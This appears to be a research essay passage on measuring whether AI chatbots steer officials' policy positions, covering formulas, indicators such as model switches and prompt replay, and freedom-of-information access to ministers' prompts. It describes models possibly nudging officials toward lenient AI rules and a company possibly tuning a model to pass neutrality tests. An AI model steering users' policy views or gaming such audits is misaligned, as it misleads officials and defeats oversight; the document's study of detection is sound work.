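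### If nobody drafts without AI

All these designs seem to need people who write without AI, and such people may become hard to find. Corpus and colleagues report that by early 2026, some visitors to Change.org's home page could no longer choose to start a petition without the AI tool. If government offices also stop offering that choice, it might appear that nobody will be able to observe what positions people would take without AI help, and so nobody will ever be able to show or refute AI influence.

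The objection is largely right for matched texts and staggered adoption, because once every office has adopted chatbots, there are none left to compare them with. But even if every official uses AI every day, experimenters can still get texts written without it by having some of them write down their position, or a full first draft, before they open the chatbot.

Experimenters can also compare two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. By the earlier pass-through formula, a text's score with a model is z + p × (m − z). If a lottery gives officials model A or model B, z, the score without AI, is the same on average in both groups and drops out of the difference between them:

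difference = p × (m_A − m_B)

Suppose A's leaning is 70 and B's is 30, and the texts average 55 with A and 51 with B. The difference of 4 is a tenth of the 40-point gap, so the pass-through is 0.1. Solving for the position without AI gives

z = (y − p × m) / (1 − p)

where y is the average with a given model. For A, that is (55 − 7) / 0.9, or 53.3, and for B it is (51 − 3) / 0.9, which is also 53.3. Model A made the texts 1.7 points stricter and model B made them 2.3 points more lenient, and no one had to write without AI to show it.

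This calculation assumes that officials follow both models to the same extent and that neither model adjusts its leaning to the user. It also misses any effect the two models share. If each adds three requirements to every bill, comparing the models won't reveal the additions, and the calculation will count them as part of the officials' own position.

Neither experiment can show what officials would write if chatbots had never existed. An official who has read chatbots' arguments for five years may repeat them when writing unaided, and one who has stopped drafting without AI may now write a worse bill on her own than she once would have. A trial measures only what the assistant changes now, for people whom AI has already affected. To measure the longer-term effect, researchers would need positions that people recorded before they relied on chatbots, and even those would become less useful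 each year as events gave officials other reasons to change their minds.

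## Indicators that could detect directional influence

An experiment measures AI influence only in the offices that agree to take part. To detect it elsewhere, someone has to monitor ordinary documents and records for an indicator, which is a measurement that researchers can repeat every month and that would change if AI systems were moving positions in one direction. The share of AI-written text can be measured from published documents alone, but it is a poor indicator because it would be much the same whether or not anyone's position had moved.

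### Five requirements

A good indicator of directional influence meets five requirements:

- Researchers state its direction in advance. "Chatbots are affecting AI bills" fits any result, while "bills drafted with this chatbot will ask less of developers" can turn out to be false.
- Its baseline keeps up with use. An AI-written paragraph in a ministerial statement was odd in 2021 and is fairly common now, so an alarm based on the 2021 figures would go off constantly.
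- It comes out differently under steering than under the rival explanations. Officials may have wanted the change themselves, they may have taken it from a source that the models also draw on, or opinion may have shifted in the country as a whole.
- It still works when everyone uses AI and there are no unassisted texts left to compare.
- It is hard to game. If an office can remove the sign without removing the influence, the indicator will soon measure only how careful offices are.

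The hardest part of detecting directional influence is ruling out other explanations. Suppose five state bills all apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A chatbot may have suggested that number to all five sponsors, or their aides may have copied it from California's law. Counting the bills that contain the number can't show which happened.

### Counts and labels

The share of AI-written text fails the first requirement because it doesn't measure direction. It is most likely to raise a false alarm when an office buys a chatbot for proofreading and rewrites everything with it, and most likely to miss influence when an official asks a chatbot for advice and then writes the clause herself. Researchers can easily update the baseline, but the share becomes useless once nearly every text has some AI wording, and anyone can lower it by rewriting a few sentences.

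Disclosure labels have the same faults and also depend on honesty. Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosures in the British and Swedish texts, so an indicator based on labels would have missed the rise in AI use. If a few offices did start labelling their texts, the indicator would flag the most candid ones. An office could also label everything, which would protect it from criticism and give readers no information. Marsh asks what readers are supposed to do with a label, and doesn't accept "be aware" as an answer.

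A better label would record which model the office used, when, and for which provisions. This would provide the exposure data needed for stronger tests, though it still wouldn't show influence.

### Drift in proportion to exposure

If chatbots shift texts in a particular direction, the texts of the offices that use them most should shift furthest. With the hypothetical gap of 20 points used earlier and a pass-through of 0.1, the average shift should be 0.4 points in an office that uses the model for 20% of its texts and 1.6 points in one that uses it for 80%.

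A general change of opinion would move light and heavy users by about the same amount, so it wouldn't explain a larger shift among heavy users. Enthusiasm for AI could explain it, because offices that like AI may both use it more and be losing patience with regulation. This could be mistaken for the model's influence. One check is to look at a topic where the same model favours stricter regulation. For example, if the model favours strict limits on pesticides and is influencing users, heavy users should be getting stricter about pesticides, and a liking for AI would be a poor explanation for that change.

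The test misses influence when all offices use AI to the same extent, because it compares offices with different levels of use. It also misses some influence when light users copy clauses from heavy users' bills. Researchers need usage records for each office, but those records can be incomplete if staff use chatbots on their own phones.

Drift in texts doesn't necessarily mean that their writers have changed their minds. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), a paper on how chatbots may change human language, argues that it is clearer that people have absorbed a model's habits if the habits persist without the model, as in spontaneous speech. The equivalent for policy would be a legislator's unscripted answers at a hearing. If her bills have become more lenient towards AI developers but her answers haven't, a chatbot may be changing her texts without changing her views.

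### When an office switches models

Officials rarely choose when their office switches chatbots, so researchers can use the timing of a switch to look for influence. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* proposes the same approach for language, treating a change in a widely used model as a shock and checking whether people's writing changes afterward.

For policy positions, the expected change follows from the earlier formula for comparing two models:

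change = p × (m_new − m_old)

If the old model's leaning is 42, the new one's is 54 and the pass-through is 0.1, the leaning of exposed texts rises by 0.1 × 12, or 1.2 points. If the office uses the model for 60% of its texts, the average across all its texts should rise by 0.72 points. An office that switched in the opposite direction should see an equal fall.

Few rival explanations fit a change in policy texts that coincides with an office's switch to a new AI model. Officials' aims don't usually change at the same time, and the laws they copy from stay the same. A shift in public opinion could coincide with the switch, but it would also show up in offices that kept their old model. The test improves as AI use spreads because more texts are exposed to the switch.

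With the standard deviation of 20 points assumed earlier, detecting a change as small as 1.2 points would take about 4,400 texts on each side of the switch, far more than any office writes on AI policy. Researchers could get around this by including other topics on which the two models differ, as in this invented example.

| Topic | Old model's leaning | New model's leaning | Predicted change in exposed texts |
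|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on AI developers | 42 | 54 | +1.2 |
| Limits on pesticides | 60 | 40 | −2.0 |
| Testing in schools | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A new minister might want stricter rules on everything, but she would be unlikely to produce a rise, a fall and no change on the same topics where each was predicted. If predicted and actual changes matched across dozens of topics, that would be strong evidence that the models influence the office. It would be less certain that they influence its AI policy by the predicted amount, because officials may follow a chatbot more closely on some subjects than on others.

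As before, the formula fails if officials don't follow both models to the same extent. Suppose their texts would score 50 without AI, the old model's leaning is 62 and the new one's is 74. If officials follow the new model only half as much, so that the pass-through falls from 0.1 to 0.05, their texts score 51.2 both before and after the switch, and the test misses the influence of both models.

### Two real switches

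Such a test could use Britain's recent move away from Redbox, an AI assistant that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built for civil servants. By summer 2025, Redbox had over 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, according to Marsh. The government was winding it down by October, as departments turned to commercial assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot and, in the Cabinet Office, Google's Gemini. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reports that similar tools came with Microsoft packages that the government had already bought. The switch suits the test because that reason has no obvious connection to anyone's views on AI regulation.

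But DSIT's *Redbox*, the official public record of the tool, lists versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini that users could choose from, so this was not a switch from one model to another. A civil servant who used Gemini in Redbox and then moved to Google's own assistant would hardly have changed models. The average user also sent only about five messages a week, so exposure was probably low.

The Department for Business and Trade could serve as a comparison group because it kept its own version of Redbox, but the two tools had diverged by the time the original team retired the Redbox code in December 2025 (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). The department's version has a "Submissions Checker" that challenges the arguments and evidence in papers for ministers, which could itself change positions.

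A switch at the US State Department was much cleaner. In March 2026 its internal chatbot, StateChat, moved from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). StateChat used one model before the switch and one after, and the date is known to within days. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services told their staff to stop using Claude at the same time, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026), so researchers could repeat the test on other subjects.

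The reason for the switch is a serious problem for texts on AI policy, though. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* describes a dispute in which Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Officials who wrote about AI that spring had just watched the president punish a company for insisting on limits, so they might have changed their positions whichever chatbot they used. The problem is less serious for texts on visas or fisheries.

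GPT-4.1's training data also ended in May 2024, 13 months before the Claude model's, and the EU's AI Act entered into force in between. If the Act no longer appeared in drafts after the switch, the cause could be a gap in the new model's training data rather than its leaning. That would still be influence, but a test of the model's opinions wouldn't have predicted it.

### If all models lean the same way

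The main weakness of the switch test is that it measures only the difference between two models. Suppose both models are 50 points more lenient than the officials who use them. With a pass-through of 0.1, every exposed text moves 5 points towards leniency, but switching from one model to the other changes nothing. A researcher who found that result reassuring would miss an influence four times as large as the one in the worked example.

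Two models could easily share the same bias. *IssueBench*, which has AI regulation among its issues, found biases that were "remarkably similar across models". *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, a separate study of writing help, found that Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT shifted readers' impressions of the writers in largely the same direction. Companies train their models on much the same public text and want to please much the same customers. Finding no change after switching models is therefore weak evidence against influence, unless other tests have already shown that the two models differ on the topic.

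### Replaying officials' prompts

Tests of a model's policy leaning could use officials' own prompts. A researcher would collect real prompts, remove confidential details and run each one many times on several models, recording the version and settings for each run. Coders would then score the answers on the chosen policy scale. The scores would show how each model leans when prompts contain officials' phrasing and their hints about what they want to hear. *IssueBench* built its test prompts from ordinary users' requests. Such prompts are a good substitute when officials' prompts are unavailable, although ordinary users seldom mention a minister or a hearing.

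One suitable prompt is already public. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. DSIT's *Response* (2025) to a freedom-of-information request includes the full answer, which lists ten reasons, including the burden of complying with data protection law. The answer then adds five "possible solutions", among them government grants and subsidies and collaborations with technology companies. Kyle had asked only for causes, so ChatGPT gave the minister responsible for AI unrequested suggestions for raising AI adoption.

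Proposing subsidies for AI looks like a push towards adoption, but it may just reflect a chatbot's habit of adding solutions to any problem. Researchers could check by replaying the question with heat pumps in place of AI. If models proposed subsidies in 18 of 20 answers about AI and 17 of 20 about heat pumps, they would be treating AI like any other slow-selling technology. If they did so in only 4 of the 20 heat pump answers, they would be giving AI special treatment. Kyle's question also presumes that adoption is too slow, and a government that was already promoting AI had probably thought of grants independently of ChatGPT.

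When all models lean the same way, replay has an advantage over a model switch because people can answer the prompts too. If experienced civil servants working without AI proposed subsidies far less often than every model did, the difference would reveal the models' shared leaning.

Replay can't show whether officials act on the answers, so a strong leaning that everyone ignores would produce a false positive. Long conversations are also difficult to replay. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, usually goes through four or five rounds with a chatbot, according to Marsh, and each prompt responds to the previous answer. The second prompt might make no sense after a different model's first answer. Replaying only the first prompt would miss any leaning that appears later. A company that recognised the test prompts could also tune its model to answer them neutrally.

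### Which suggestions survive editing

Another possible indicator is whether officials keep a chatbot's suggestions on AI policy more often than its suggestions on control topics. If they kept 70% of its suggestions about AI and 50% of those about food safety, they might be checking the ones about AI less carefully. They might also know less about AI, or the suggestions might be better. No published study seems to measure this in policy texts.

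The survival rate alone can miss a strong push, as an invented example shows.

| Topic | Effect of the suggestion | Suggested | Kept | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy | Lighter rules | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| AI policy | Stricter rules | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Food safety | Lighter rules | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Food safety | Stricter rules | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Officials are equally careful in all four rows, yet the AI policy texts end up with 30 more suggestions for lighter rules than for stricter ones. This imbalance comes from what the chatbot suggested, not from how much of it officials kept. If the chatbot had made 50 suggestions each way and officials had kept only the lenient ones, the officials would have caused the imbalance. Researchers should therefore report both how many suggestions a model makes in each direction and how many of those suggestions people keep.

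To count how many of a chatbot's suggestions reach the final policy, researchers need both the chatbot's draft and the final text. They should match provisions rather than sentences, so that a suggestion still counts if an official rewords it.

### Who first proposed a clause

With prompt logs, a reviewer can check more directly by tracing a clause in the final text back to its first appearance, whether in the official's prompt, a document she attached or the chatbot's answer. In Kingsland, this could separate the noise limits that came from DeKalb County's draft from anything ChatGPT added.

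A single log can show influence but not a direction across many texts. Suppose reviewers study many offices and find 200 clauses on developers' duties that first appeared in a chatbot's answer. Of these, 130 make the duties lighter, compared with 100 of 200 clauses that people proposed in the same bills. The difference of 15 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

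Division of labour is a more likely explanation for lenient AI-drafted clauses. Officials who have written the duties themselves may ask a chatbot to suggest exemptions, and every exemption makes the bill more lenient. Reviewers would have to read the request that preceded each clause and exclude from their analysis the clauses that did what the official had asked.

Logs also miss ideas that officials got from a chatbot elsewhere, and an official may have thought of a clause weeks before it first appeared in a chatbot's answer. The method would still rule out more rival explanations than most methods if officials didn't control the evidence, but anyone who expects a review can delete a session or use a personal account.

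| Indicator | Direction set in advance | Baseline keeps up | Rules out rivals | Works when everyone uses AI | Hard to game | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-written text | No | Yes | No | No | No | Published texts |
| Disclosure labels | No | Partly | No | No | No | A disclosure rule that offices obey |
| Drift in proportion to exposure | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only if use varies | Partly | Scored texts and usage by office |
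| Change after a model switch | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if the models differ | Mostly | Scored texts, the date and both leanings |
| Prompt replay | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Officials' prompts |
| Survival of suggestions | Yes, if counted by direction | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | AI drafts and final texts |
| First proposer in prompt logs | Yes, across many offices | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Full logs and attachments |

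The model switch is the best indicator, but it requires replaying prompts to measure each model's leaning realistically, and checking logs to confirm that the clauses behind a shift came from the model. Outsiders can score published texts without permission, but they need officials' prompts for most of the rest.

### Getting access to prompts

Freedom-of-information laws let people request records that public bodies hold, but success can depend on how the request is worded. In January 2025, someone requested Kyle's entire ChatGPT history. DSIT refused because the account mixed official and personal prompts, and separating them would exceed the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. It suggested requesting only the official prompts, in plain text. In response to that narrower request, the department released seven questions in March. Two were about podcasts Kyle might appear on, and others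 were requests to explain antimatter and quantum physics.

Later requests failed. When someone asked for the prompts of four other DSIT ministers, DSIT confirmed that it held relevant information but refused the request as "vexatious", a legal term that covers requests whose burden is out of proportion to their value. It refused a request for all ministers' chatbot records on grounds of cost. In *FOI2025-00220* (2025), DSIT replied that it held no transcripts of ministers' ChatGPT conversations through government email accounts. That reply could be accurate even if the department held ministers' prompts from other accounts or other chatbots.

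In principle, freedom of information law covers the records researchers need. According to the ICO's guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, prompts that staff write for work are subject to disclosure along with the answers, and a public body must search any AI tool that stores them. But the guidance also allows public bodies to refuse requests on grounds of cost and burden, and a request for thousands of prompts is much more likely to be refused on those grounds than a request for seven.

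Governments can also deny AI use by defining it narrowly. When AlgorithmWatch requested Wildberger's prompts, Germany's digital ministry denied that he had used chatbots as minister, despite his own account of using them regularly. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. Both answers may be correct if only official use counts, but ministers' thinking affects policy even when they do it outside official work.

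Asking only about ministers' use of chatbots can miss most of the exposure, because a minister who does not use one may still sign a paper that an official drafted with one. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, have not used chatbots for ministerial business, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). A government spokesperson added that AI tools support the work the two ministers direct.

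Many records also disappear before anyone asks for them. Redbox kept users' data for 30 days and, according to DSIT, not even administrators could read it. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* reports no logged visits to ChatGPT from ministers' official devices, but officials keep those logs for only six months. Switching models can also destroy the records that would help explain the switch's effects. DefenseScoop reports that Pentagon users were due to lose their chat histories when they moved from an older chatbot, NIPRGPT, to a platform with Gemini.

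A government could keep its policy teams' AI logs for a few years, let an independent auditor read them in confidence, and publish only totals, such as how many clauses on developers' duties first came from a model and whether they tightened or loosened those duties. Publishing totals rather than every prompt would protect confidential advice and personal data, which short retention protects now. This approach would also avoid relying on volunteers, since offices that hand over complete histories, as Kingsland did, may differ from those that refuse.

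### Use counts as a first alarm

Until such audits exist, counts of AI-written text have the advantage that anyone can make them. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running a detector every month on a fixed set of sources, with selection rules registered in advance. They note that American agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and auditors have found errors and gaps in the inventories. Detectors could reveal AI use that the inventories omit.

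A count of AI wording shows where exposure to AI models is highest, and so where a leaning in those models could do the most damage. In an invented example, 20 of 400 government offices have been steered, and reviewers have time to examine 100. If they choose at random, they can expect to find 5. If 12 of the 20 are among the 100 offices with the most AI wording, reviewers who start there can find 12. This advantage disappears once all offices have about the same amount of AI wording. Reviewers should also examine a few offices with little or none, to learn how many steered offices the count misses.

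The counts are worth keeping because a second look takes little effort, while unnoticed steering could affect laws for years. A low threshold for looking more closely is therefore reasonable, but the threshold for a public accusation should be much higher. At the British false positive rate from 2021, a detector would flag about 12 of every 500 statements that a ministry's staff wrote without AI. An official who wrote one of the 12 would have trouble proving that she had no help, because an empty chat history could mean she had deleted it. People writing in a second language may be at greater risk, since earlier research that Atkinson and O'Bryan cite found detectors biased against non-native writers of English.

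An accusation can also damage a policy that deserves support. A company that opposes a duty to report AI accidents could argue that a chatbot wrote the rule, without discussing whether the duty makes sense. South Africa withdrew its whole draft policy within days of the reports about its references. Those references were false, but a mistaken detector result could put a minister under similar pressure.

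Atkinson and O'Bryan warn of "misleading accusations" and of governments speeding up their own AI adoption because they think a rival is ahead. They recommend that public reports focus on overall trends, uncertainty and supporting evidence rather than confident claims about single documents. Officials who expect to be shamed for a flagged paragraph could also move their drafting to personal phones and reword the results, which would reduce the number of paragraphs flagged and leave auditors with no log to read.
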